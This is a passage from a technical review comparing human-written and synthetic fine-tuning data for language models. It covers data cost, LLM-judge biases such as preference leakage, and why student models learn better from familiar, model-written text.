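The selection of examples might explain part of these differences. To equalise the number of demonstrations, Ma and colleagues had a model score theirs and kept the best, which for the Llama comparison meant the top 11% of 453,055. Selection seemed to help with the Gemma data, where training on the best 200,000 demonstrations gave a slightly higher score than the 6.40 from training on the full dataset. But 6.40 is still well above Magpie's 5.82, and Xu and colleagues had filtered Magpie's Gemma data too. Human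 instructions probably do have an advantage, but a somewhat smaller one than the table suggests.

Ma and colleagues tested three other students, comparing their full Llama dataset with a Magpie dataset from a smaller Llama teacher. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B also did better with human instructions, but OLMo 2 13B scored 6.49 with them and 6.85 with Magpie. As a possible explanation, Ma and colleagues point out that this version of Magpie contained multi-turn conversations and theirs did not. Consistent with this, OLMo scored higher on the first turn with human instructions (7.50 against 7.16) but much lower on the second (5.39 against 6.50). However, the explanation is incomplete, because the other three students did better on the second turn with the single-turn data.

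These results don't favour human responses, because neither dataset contained any. If anything, the experiments show how much a better teacher matters. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the website's original responses, which came from 2023 chatbots, it scored 4.15, even when they picked the best response wherever an instruction had several. New responses from Llama 3.1 405B raised the score by 2.7 points to 6.82, compared with a difference of 0.6 or 0.7 points from changing who wrote the instructions.

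### What the same money buys

The main attraction of synthetic data is its low price, which comparisons with equal numbers of examples don't account for. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the two kinds of data at equal spending. It prices a human example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at 1.0 cent for general helpfulness or 1.9 cents for summarising. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

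Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples that each had a prompt and two responses, one preferred over the other. They first used SFT on the preferred responses, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. For the synthetic data, the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model wrote both sides of each conversation, using personas for variety, and Qwen 3 32B voted 32 times on which of the two final responses was better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b evaluated the trained models by comparing their responses with reference responses from a human-judged dataset.

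Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and for summarising mostly within the first $100, after which it stopped helping. Olmo 3 7B got worse at $1,000. Its win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that data from one small teacher and one judge can improve a model only up to a point, and that further training on it can do harm.

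HelpSteer3, the best human data source for helpfulness, barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 examples, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but not for Olmo.

Human data never matched synthetic data on summarising. The Llama model reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% at its best with synthetic data. Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, started at 41% and dropped to 20% after $300 of human data. It took about $7,800 of human data to return to 41%, and $15,600 raised it only to 53%.

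Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between the two sources, with 95–99% going to human data. For helpfulness, 5% of the budget buys over 60,000 synthetic examples, compared with 9,500 human examples for the other 95%. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone. For summarising, the Llama models trained on mixtures reached only 52–56%, worse than those trained on either source alone.

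This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Tülu result, because the experiments measured different things. Tülu's mix combined datasets that taught different skills, and its score was averaged over six benchmarks. Banerjee and colleagues tested one skill at a time, where a second source has less to add. They also held each mixture to a demanding standard, the best result from any synthetic budget.

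### Where the prices came from

The $1.30 figure comes from an Anthropic project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for about 45,000 conversations in which they tried to make a model misbehave. It is a plausible price for chatting with a model and judging its replies. Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions held for any price between $1.00 and $1.60.

However, it is far too low for a carefully written demonstration. The lowest median rate for professional work on the AI Training Rate Card is $24 an hour, so a demonstration that takes half an hour to write would cost $12. At that price, $13,000 would buy just under 1,100 demonstrations, about as many as in LIMA. This experiment doesn't show how a set like LIMA's would compare with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data.

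The synthetic price, by contrast, is too high for SFT alone because it includes the judge's votes. For the helpfulness data, generating text with the teacher model cost about $16 in total, and the judge's votes cost $1,053. A developer who only wanted demonstrations could skip the votes and pay about 0.015 cents per demonstration.

Neither price includes the cost of making the teacher, Tülu 3. It had already been through SFT, partly on responses from GPT-4o, and the synthetic data passed on some of what it had learned from them. The base model trained on human data didn't have that help. The comparison is fair for a developer today, who can download Tülu 3 for free, but it doesn't show that a few hundred dollars can replace the work that went into the teacher.

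Tülu 3 8B is also a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three students. This may have given that student an advantage if, as Ren and colleagues argue, models learn more easily from text that resembles their own output. That advantage wouldn't explain why synthetic data also worked for the other two students.

### How much of the human data people wrote

The word "human" in *Human or Synthetic?* refers mainly to the preferences. Models wrote most of the responses in the human datasets too:

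| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who chose between them |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Models | Annotators following detailed guidelines |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | Models | Crowd workers |
| TL;DR | Several models, and some Reddit users summarising their own posts | Paid annotators |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Reddit users | Reddit users, through their votes |

When HelpSteer3 caught up at $13,000, SFT was training the students on model-written responses that people had selected, which are synthetic demonstrations by the definitions used here. The result shows that careful human judgement helps at a large enough scale, but it shows very little about human writing.

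SHP is the only one of the four in which people wrote all the responses, and it did worst. Its models ended up below the untrained base model in all three families. Banerjee and colleagues give three likely reasons:

- A comment's score on Reddit depends on jokes, timing and the habits of the community as well as on whether the comment helps.
- The responses are forum comments, so SFT teaches the model to write like a forum user. The judge compares this with responses from an assistant and doesn't reward it.
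- SHP-trained models varied more in the length of their responses than any others, which suggests that the data gave them a less consistent style to learn.

They tried to improve the dataset by using only four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair per post and requiring the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score. This didn't close the gap in any model family, and they conclude that the votes, rather than the topics, are probably the problem. But the filtered comments were still forum comments, so the second reason remains just as plausible. Testing the models after SFT and before DPO would help to distinguish the two explanations, because SFT uses only the preferred comment.

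SHP is a poor representative of human-written demonstrations because nobody wrote its comments to show an assistant how to behave. LIMA also used answers from internet forums, but only a few hundred that Zhou and colleagues had carefully selected. Anthropic's data did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts for helpfulness came from the same collection as Anthropic's data. Banerjee and colleagues say buyers should check a human dataset rather than assume it is the gold standard.

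### The same tasks on the web

The closest approach to the ideal design comes from web agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a browser. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, collected 2,700 demonstrations from crowd workers and 2,700 from an agent built on Google's Gemini, using the same task instructions for both. A demonstration here is a sequence of clicks, scrolls and typing. They fine-tuned the same model on each set and measured how often it completed the tasks in three benchmarks:

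| Demonstrations | DeepShop (%) | WebVoyager (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 19.8 | 35.4 | 9.0 |
| Synthetic | 24.4 | 53.0 | 16.8 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that people take detours as they explore unfamiliar websites, and that a student model then imitates those detours. The Gemini agent also had an advantage over the crowd workers because it read the page's accessibility tree, a structured text description that labels buttons and links. This probably helped it take more direct routes.

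In a larger experiment, adding 28,000 human demonstrations to 106,000 synthetic ones made almost no difference. The score on WebVoyager rose from 67.8% to 68.5%, and the score on Online-Mind2Web fell from 22.0% to 21.4%.

LLM judges decided whether each task was complete, which depends less on taste than choosing the better of two essays. Gupta and colleagues used WebVoyager's LLM judge to discard the agent's failed attempts, while people checked the human demonstrations, so the synthetic data may have been particularly well suited to that judge. But the model trained on synthetic data also scored nearly twice as high as the one trained on human data on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge.

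This probably does not apply to writing. A developer may want to keep the variety between writers in essays, even though a detour is a flaw in a demonstration of how to buy a kettle.

### Judges that like long answers, or their own

The chat comparisons all relied on LLM judges, so their results depend on how well those LLMs judge quality. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rates GPT-4 gave their 13B models and the average number of unique tokens in a response. Longer responses can be better, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 was biased. But ShareGPT's responses average 358 tokens and Dolly's 91, so a judge biased towards length would favour the ShareGPT model regardless of its other merits. Such a bias would also help to explain why the OpenAssistant model did so well, since that dataset's responses average 213 tokens.

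Length can't explain the helpfulness results in *Human or Synthetic?*, where responses averaged 82 tokens from models trained on synthetic data and 288 from those trained on HelpSteer3. For summarising, the averages were 92 tokens with synthetic data and 213 with human data, and the judge's instructions required conciseness. This requirement probably widened the gap in results, though a summary ought to be short.

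Judges may also prefer text like their own, though this bias varies between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text, and three showed no clear bias. On a scale where zero means no bias, the results ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

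This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model might prefer its own responses because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge often makes mistakes on the same hard questions it got wrong as an author, so it may approve its own wrong answer by mistake rather than because of a bias towards its own answers. The paper proposes testing whether the judge favours its own wrong answer more than a similar wrong answer from another model of about the same ability.

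A popular explanation for self-preference bias is that judge models rate text higher when it is predictable to them, as most of their own output is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing how judges evaluated their own and other models' responses at similar levels of perplexity. Among the most predictable responses, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one. Predictability therefore doesn't fully explain the bias, at least for code.

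### When the judge is related to the teacher

In most comparisons of training data, the judge model grades student models, not its own writing, but some of those students may have been trained on output from the judge or a closely related model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data.

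In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each responded to the same 30,000 prompts, and a copy of the same base model was fine-tuned on each set of responses. The three teacher models then judged the fine-tuned students against each other. Impartial judges would roughly agree on which student was better, regardless of which teacher's responses it was trained on.

For each pair of students, the leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is with its own teacher as judge than the average from both teachers. Suppose that GPT-4o prefers its own student 62% of the time, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student only 38% of the time. The average is 50%, and 62% is higher by 24% of that. If the same holds for Gemini's student, the score is 24%, close to the real result for this pair:

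| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B as student (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B as student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but the last row suggests that it depends heavily on the models. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, and one biased judge is enough to produce a high score. If GPT-4o split its votes evenly and Gemini preferred its own student 74% of the time, the pair would still score about 25%.

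In further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, replacing each judge with a different recent model from the same company reduced the leakage score from 23.6% to 8.9%, and using much older models reduced it to 2.8%. When Li and colleagues mixed human-written demonstrations into the synthetic data, leakage fell roughly in line with the synthetic share. The score was only 5.2% when the teachers supplied preferences for DPO instead of responses for SFT. Students seem to pick up the traits that the judge scores highly mainly by copying its text.

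The students copy mostly style. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style. The judges did little or no better than chance at recognising their own students, so their bias did not depend on recognising them. A small classifier trained for the job identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Leakage was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as maths.

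These experiments compared synthetic datasets with each other. In a comparison with human-written data, only the synthetic side can have a teacher related to the judge, so any leakage favours the synthetic data. The Tülu experiment has the highest risk of leakage, because GPT-4 judged models that had trained on GPT-4's responses. But those responses made up only about 11% of the mix, so leakage probably accounts for a small part of the 18-point gap on AlpacaEval at 65B. In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, both datasets had the same teacher, so leakage should affect them about equally. The connection was more distant in *Human or Synthetic?*, where the judge came from OpenAI and the teacher had learned partly from GPT-4o.

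### Checking the judges against people

One way to address these worries is to check whether people agree with the judge. In the Tülu experiment they did, choosing the model trained with synthetic data 71% of the time, excluding ties. People can also be swayed by length and confidence, as the crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT were, but they don't share a teacher with the model.

Two of the researchers behind *Human or Synthetic?* judged 50 comparisons for each task without relying on gpt-oss-20b:

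| Agreement | Helpfulness (%) | Summarising (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 80 | 60 |
| Between the judge and each person | 72 and 76 | 78 and 66 |

By this measure, the judge is about as reliable as another person. But with only 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by ten points. More importantly, an agreement rate doesn't show which model the disagreements favour. A judge that disagreed with people a quarter of the time, always in favour of the same model, could turn a true win rate of 50% into 75%.

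Li and colleagues tested the direction of GPT-4's bias as a judge, using comparisons that people had already judged, in which one response came from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca that had learned from OpenAI's models. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring that model was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of human judgements reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but telling GPT-4 to avoid bias didn't help. Anyone comparing human and synthetic data with an LLM judge could run the same check with modest effort.

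The table summarises who wrote and judged what in each experiment.

| Experiment | Instructions | Responses | Held fixed | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | People, templates and models | Human mix, with or without added model responses | Base model | Benchmarks, GPT-4 and 18 people | Synthetic data helped with chat and code |
| Ma and colleagues | People or models | Models | Base model, teacher, number | GPT-4 | Human instructions did better |
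| Banerjee and colleagues | People or a model | Mostly models, but Reddit users in SHP | Base model, budget | gpt-oss-20b | Synthetic data did better for the money |
| Gupta and colleagues | People and models | Crowd workers or a Gemini agent | Base model, tasks, number | LLM judges | Synthetic data did better |
| Li and colleagues | Existing public prompts | Three different models | Base model, prompts, number | The same three models | Judges favoured their own students in two of three pairs |

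## Why responses that resemble the learner's own text are easier to learn from

The web agents trained on a model's demonstrations did better than those trained on people's, even with the same tasks and number of examples. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found similar gaps in maths and proposed a general explanation. They argue that a language model learns more from familiar text, meaning text it can already predict fairly well, and that other models' text is more familiar to it than people's.

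### The same problems with different solutions

Ren and colleagues took 1,000 training problems each from GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH, and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They also used two smaller sets of Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. People had already written a solution or explanation for every problem, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new ones. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

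| Student and task | Before training | Human solutions | GPT-4's solutions | Claude's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Mistral, algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Mistral, ECQA | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Mistral, MBPP | | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 2, algebra | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
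| Llama 2, ECQA | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama 2, MBPP | | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 2, HumanEval | | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

Training Mistral on a thousand human-written solutions barely improved its GSM8K score, while training it on GPT-4's solutions raised the score by 18 points. The differences were smaller for Llama 2 and almost disappeared for code. On HumanEval, Llama 2 solved 24 of the 164 problems after training on human solutions, 26 after training on GPT-4's, and 23 after training on Claude's.

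Models trained on human solutions sometimes did better on tasks outside the training data. When Llama 2 was trained on algebra, it scored 36.0% on GSM8K with human solutions, 35.0% with GPT-4's and 31.7% with Claude's. Mistral, however, scored higher with GPT-4's solutions (55.3%) than with human ones (26.4%).

Ren and colleagues measured familiarity by each student's perplexity on the solutions before training. Mistral's perplexity on GSM8K was 4.54 for the human solutions and 2.35 for GPT-4's. The human solutions had higher perplexity in every dataset, for both students.

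### More detail or more familiar wording

GPT-4's solutions also tend to be longer and to skip fewer steps. One human algebra solution finds a distance in a single line, then adds a second method. GPT-4's solution to the same problem states the formula, substitutes the numbers and simplifies one line at a time. A student model might learn more from GPT-4's solution simply because it includes every step.

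Ren and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 produce several versions of the solutions. These are the algebra results for Mistral:

| Solutions | Average tokens | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 163 | 5.83 | 20.6 |
| Human, restated by GPT-4 in its own words | 267 | 3.51 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 329 | 2.20 | 30.2 |
| Human, expanded into steps but keeping the wording | 370 | 2.65 | 21.0 |
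| GPT-4, told to go step by step | 452 | 2.25 | 23.9 |
| Human, expanded in more detail but keeping the wording | 484 | 2.62 | 22.3 |

The three longest versions were clearly worse than GPT-4's direct answers, so extra detail can't be the main advantage. But the table also counts against the familiarity explanation. The step-by-step solutions had almost the same perplexity as the direct ones but scored six points lower, and the best version had higher perplexity than any other except the original human solutions. The two versions that worked well were the ones in which GPT-4 used its own words and chose the length.

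A paraphrasing experiment provides better evidence that familiarity helps. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then used perplexity to put the more predictable version of each answer in one training set and the less predictable version in another. Training on the more predictable set gave better results in all 12 comparisons, though one was nearly a tie. Mistral scored 30.3% after training on the more predictable versions of GPT-4's algebra answers and 23.1% after training on the less predictable ones. Wording clearly matters, although paraphrasing can also introduce calculation errors, and the prompt told the models not to correct any mistakes they found.

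### Solutions that the student wrote itself

Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite human solutions in its own style, with two of its own correct answers as examples, and kept the rewrites that still reached the right answer. If GPT-4's solutions help only because GPT-4 is better at math, training Mistral on these rewrites should work no better than training it on the human solutions.

| Task | Share of rewrites kept (%) | Human solutions: accuracy (%) | Mistral's rewrites: accuracy (%) |
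|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.7 | 43.4 | 51.0 |
| ECQA | 91.2 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Algebra | 24.0 | 20.6 | 19.6 |

On GSM8K, training on the rewrites closed nearly half the gap to training on GPT-4's solutions, without a stronger teacher. The algebra comparison is unfair to the rewrites because only 240 of them were kept. Mistral scored 17.4% when trained on the human solutions to those same 240 problems, about two points lower than with the rewrites, though a gap that size could be due to chance on a test of 752 problems.

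In another experiment, the student answered each question and GPT-4 corrected any mistakes, changing as little as possible. Ren and colleagues also gave each student the other's corrected answers. Averaging the results over all five tasks gives:

| Source of the solutions | Mistral as student (%) | Llama 2 as student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4 | 46.8 | 31.9 |
| Mistral, corrected by GPT-4 | 46.8 | 32.2 |
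| Llama 2, corrected by GPT-4 | 46.9 | 33.2 |

Corrected answers from a small model were as useful as GPT-4's, which is strong evidence that GPT-4's advantage over the human solutions didn't come from its superior reasoning. But Mistral did no better with its own answers than with Llama 2's, even though it had lower perplexity on its own (2.47 versus 3.51). Llama 2 gained one point from using its own answers. Almost all the benefit came from using text written by a chat model, and the choice of chat model made little difference.

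### Where perplexity goes wrong

Perplexity measures how predictable one exact wording is. A student may be likely to give the same solution in other words, which perplexity doesn't count. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, define the familiarity of a response ŷ as its average similarity to what the student M would write:

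$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_M}\left[s(y, \hat{y})\right]$$

Here, s measures how similar two responses are in meaning. If s is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, F is the probability of the response's exact wording, and perplexity ranks responses of equal length in the same order as F.

Perplexity can also be too low to show how much a response differs from the learner's own text. Repetition lowers it, because a sentence is easier to predict once a similar one has appeared. When GPT-4o wrote deliberately redundant explanations for ECQA, Mistral's perplexity was 4.94 on them and 5.55 on ordinary direct answers, although Mistral would rarely write so repetitively itself.

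Ren and colleagues therefore proposed "self-aligned perplexity". They put the student's answer to one question into the prompt for a different question, as an example of the style to follow, and then measure the student's perplexity on a teacher's response to the second question. The example raises the perplexity of responses written in other styles. On GSM8K, ordinary perplexity was lower for Claude's direct answers than for GPT-4o's step-by-step ones, but self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step answers, which produced the better Mistral model (62.7% against 59.2%).

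The developer averages this score over about 50 examples from each teacher and prompt, then uses the teacher and prompt with the lowest average to generate the full dataset. Across three students and a range of tasks, accuracy averaged 64.2% with this approach, compared with 63.0% for the average method and 63.5% for always using Claude's direct answers. The rank correlation between the scores and the students' results was only 0.34 to 0.49, even on tasks where the choice mattered most. The approach takes little computation and can help avoid a bad choice, but familiarity measured by this score leaves most of the variation in the students' results unexplained.

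Familiarity doesn't predict one result in the same work. When the human answer was only a label, training on it sometimes led to better performance on that task than training on model-written reasoning, though it hurt performance on other tasks more.

### Picking the likeliest response

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) presents GRAPE, a method that collects responses from several models and, separately for each instruction, keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. The students were base models, so the experiments are a better test for developers starting SFT from scratch.

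In the first experiment, six models generated solutions to about 80,000 reasoning and coding problems, and a filter removed wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% after training on the solutions to which it assigned the highest probability. It averaged 38.8% with solutions from the strongest teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, and 31.7% with three times as many solutions picked at random.

They then applied GRAPE to 350,400 instructions from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 datasets that already had at least two responses. These are averages over a mix of chat, knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding scores:

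| Response used for each instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least likely | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |

(The paper's table labels the last row "Highest", presumably meaning highest perplexity.) The order is the same for all three students, and the instructions don't change, so this is good evidence that fit matters. But the responses differ in more than fit. The probability of a whole response falls with every token added, so the rule as written favours short responses unless the program adjusts for length. A model also tends to assign higher probability to standard, clearly explained solutions than to eccentric ones, and the standard solutions may be better training data for any student.

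### Text that is too familiar

If familiarity were all that mattered, the best training data would be the student's own unedited output. But that teaches it nothing on average. The gradient for token k's score is its probability p_k minus the one-hot target, which also averages p_k when the student samples its own demonstrations. The average gradient is therefore

$$p_k - p_k = 0$$

Training on such text only moves the model about at random. Anything useful has to come from a filter, a correction or extra information.

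Zhang and colleagues observed this limit when they fine-tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on those solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4% when trained this way, compared with 36.8% when trained on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety, though the fine-tuned model may also have made more mistakes than the original teachers.

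In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied how familiar solutions should be to the model that learns from them. They had eleven teacher models write long solutions to 5,000 maths problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's set. In a comparison of six teachers for Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small's solutions were the most predictable, with an average loss of 0.55 per token, and training on them gave a score of 47.6%. Qwen 3 8B's solutions had a loss of 0.65 and gave 52.0%, while GPT-OSS 20B's had a loss of 1.36 and gave 42.7%.

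They suggest that useful text is surprising but not alien. A good next token may have a low probability and still be near the top of the student's list of candidates. Their measure adds up the tokens' positions on that list and divides by the total loss, and a low ratio is good. For a single token, the arithmetic works like this:

| Token | Probability | Position | Loss | Position divided by loss |
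|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too familiar | 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| Useful | 0.1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.87 |
| Too strange | 0.0001 | 500 | 9.21 | 54 |

The probabilities are invented, but on the real data the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' scores. That is much stronger than the correlations for self-aligned perplexity, though the two measures were tested on different tasks, and only the ratio was tested on long mathematical reasoning.

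### Base models and faulty solutions

Ren and colleagues' 2024 experiments used Mistral Instruct and Llama 2 Chat, which had already learned to write like assistants. Unsurprisingly, both models assigned high probability to assistant-like text. A base model might assign it lower probability.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on solutions written by humans or by the 27B chat version of Gemma 2. The base version of Gemma 2 2B reached 17% on MATH with the human solutions, 23% with the chat model's correct solutions, and 19% even with solutions that ended in the wrong answer. The advantage of model-written solutions therefore isn't limited to students that are chat models, though base models from 2024 may well have been pretrained on plenty of chatbot text.

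Many of the "wrong" solutions contained mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues examined ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the wrong ones had only minor errors, while four of the right ones were fundamentally flawed. When they had the teacher deliberately write thoroughly flawed solutions, accuracy fell to 8%. The student's loss at the start of training was 0.59 on these solutions and 0.57 on the correct ones, so bad reasoning can be about as familiar to the student as good reasoning.

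The teacher also paraphrased the human solutions without adding detail. Training on these paraphrases raised Gemma 2 2B from 17% to 20% and the 9B version from 30% to 37%, higher than the 34% it reached with the teacher's own correct solutions. Yet perplexity fell only slightly, from 3.996 to 3.873. Either text can become much more familiar to the model with little change in perplexity, or the paraphrases helped for some other reason, such as a clearer layout.

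Rewriting the human solutions could change more than their style. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, avoided this by leaving the solutions unchanged and masking the 20–24% of tokens to which the student gave a probability below 0.4. Ordinary training on the human solutions lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MATH score by 17.8% (relative), while training with the mask raised it by 6.4%. Training on the student's own correct solutions raised it by 9.6%.

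Since the text was identical, the surprising tokens must have caused the damage. But this student was already good enough at maths that ordinary SFT made it worse. Masking mainly stopped it from learning bad habits. With a weaker student, masking would also prevent it from learning things it needed to know but found surprising.

### Legal summaries

Most of this evidence comes from maths and code, where human solutions are often terse. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, used a task in which experts and models both wrote summaries of about 250 words. They trained Qwen 3 models on summaries of 1,000 Canadian legal opinions, then measured what share of the important arguments each trained model's summaries covered.

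| Source of the summaries | Median perplexity across students | Coverage, 0.6B student (%) | Coverage, 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 40.8 | 65.8 |
| Legal experts | 34.1–76.5 | 59.9 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.6–28.8 | 55.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.7–19.3 | 62.1 | 78.1 |

The two teachers' summaries covered almost the same share of the arguments, 74.2% for GPT-5 mini and 73.8% for Qwen 3 14B, so the difference between their students probably reflects how well the summaries fit each student. Qwen's summaries also helped a Llama student that the experts' summaries harmed. But the smallest student learned more from the experts' summaries than from GPT-5 mini's, even though the experts' had much higher perplexity.

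Elaraby and colleagues stress that the link with perplexity is only a correlation. The training set-up may also have put the experts' summaries at a disadvantage. The student models received only the first 4,096 tokens of each opinion, while the experts had presumably read to the end, where a court often gives its decision. The experts' summaries could therefore include rulings that were missing from the students' input.

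### The missing experiment

A decisive test would separate familiarity from quality by comparing students with different styles. Each student should learn best from responses close to its own style if familiarity is what matters, while all students should learn best from the same responses if some are better regardless of style.

Yang and colleagues came closest to this with their 55 teacher-student pairs. Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions led to higher scores than training on Qwen 3 8B's for two students (77.1% against 74.6% for Qwen 3 14B, and 28.1% against 26.5% for Llama 3.1 8B), but lower scores for the other three. The best data therefore depends on the student. However, models wrote all of these solutions, and the strongest student gained more from R1's than from those of a smaller model in its own family, so the student's ability may have mattered more than style.

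To address the gap between human and model responses, the test would also need pairs of responses that people have checked for matching facts, steps, layout and length, and that differ only in how predictable they are to the student. People would have to do some of the rewriting, because otherwise the more predictable version would always be the one a model had edited. The student should be a base model whose pretraining text predates chatbots, and the tasks should include ordinary requests such as letters and advice. None of these studies combines all these controls, and none had people rewrite responses in a model's style.

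## Having the learner restate demonstrations, and the effect on forgetting

Mistral, the student model, rewrote human maths solutions in its own style, producing demonstrations that combined human content with the student's wording. This approach falls between human-written and synthetic demonstrations. Researchers have developed several forms of it, partly in the hope that training on text closer to the student's own also reduces forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new.

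### Why SFT is off-policy

SFT is off-policy because the student is trained only to continue text it didn't write, whereas in use it has to continue from its own tokens. If it miscopies a 17 from the question as 71, a training set of correct solutions contains no examples of what to do next.

In reinforcement learning, a model's "policy" is how it chooses what to do. On-policy training uses text sampled from the student in its current state. Text from any other source is off-policy, whether a person or a stronger model wrote it. Even the student's own saved responses become slightly off-policy once training has changed the student.

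The worry is that errors compound. One mistake puts the student in a context unlike its training data, where a second mistake is more likely. To see how bad this could get, let ε be the chance of a mistake at each token while the text so far matches the demonstrator's, and assume that every token after the first mistake is bad. A first mistake at position t in a response of T tokens spoils T − t + 1 tokens, so the expected number of bad tokens is at most

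$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With one mistake per thousand tokens, this gives about 5 bad tokens in a response of 100 and 20 in a response of 200. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell give the looser bound T²ε in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). They also show that errors need only grow in proportion to T if an expert advises on the situations the learner actually reaches and the learner can recover from a mistake with limited further error.

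Language models are probably far from the worst case. The bound counts any difference from the demonstrator as a mistake, though another word is often just as good. It also assumes no recovery, whereas pretraining data contains many examples of mistakes and corrections. Errors compounding is more plausible in a long calculation or a fifty-click browser session than in a two-sentence answer.

### Rewriting the demonstrations before training

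In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), Yang, Pang and colleagues proposed having the student rewrite its own training data. The student receives each instruction with its demonstration, writes a new response, and is then trained on the new responses with ordinary SFT. The new responses are synthetic demonstrations by the definition used here, even when a person worked out the content.

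Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, used simple rewriting as a baseline for a more elaborate method. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on chemistry or medical questions and checked its scores on five benchmarks of maths and general knowledge. Rewriting made little difference to accuracy on the new task, but it prevented about half the drop in the benchmark scores after chemistry training and about two-thirds after medical training.

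Rewrites can lose content or introduce errors, as most of Mistral's algebra rewrites did. They are also only partly on-policy. The student wrote them with the demonstration in view, so they may contain steps it would not produce on its own. The rewrites also stay fixed while training changes the student.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

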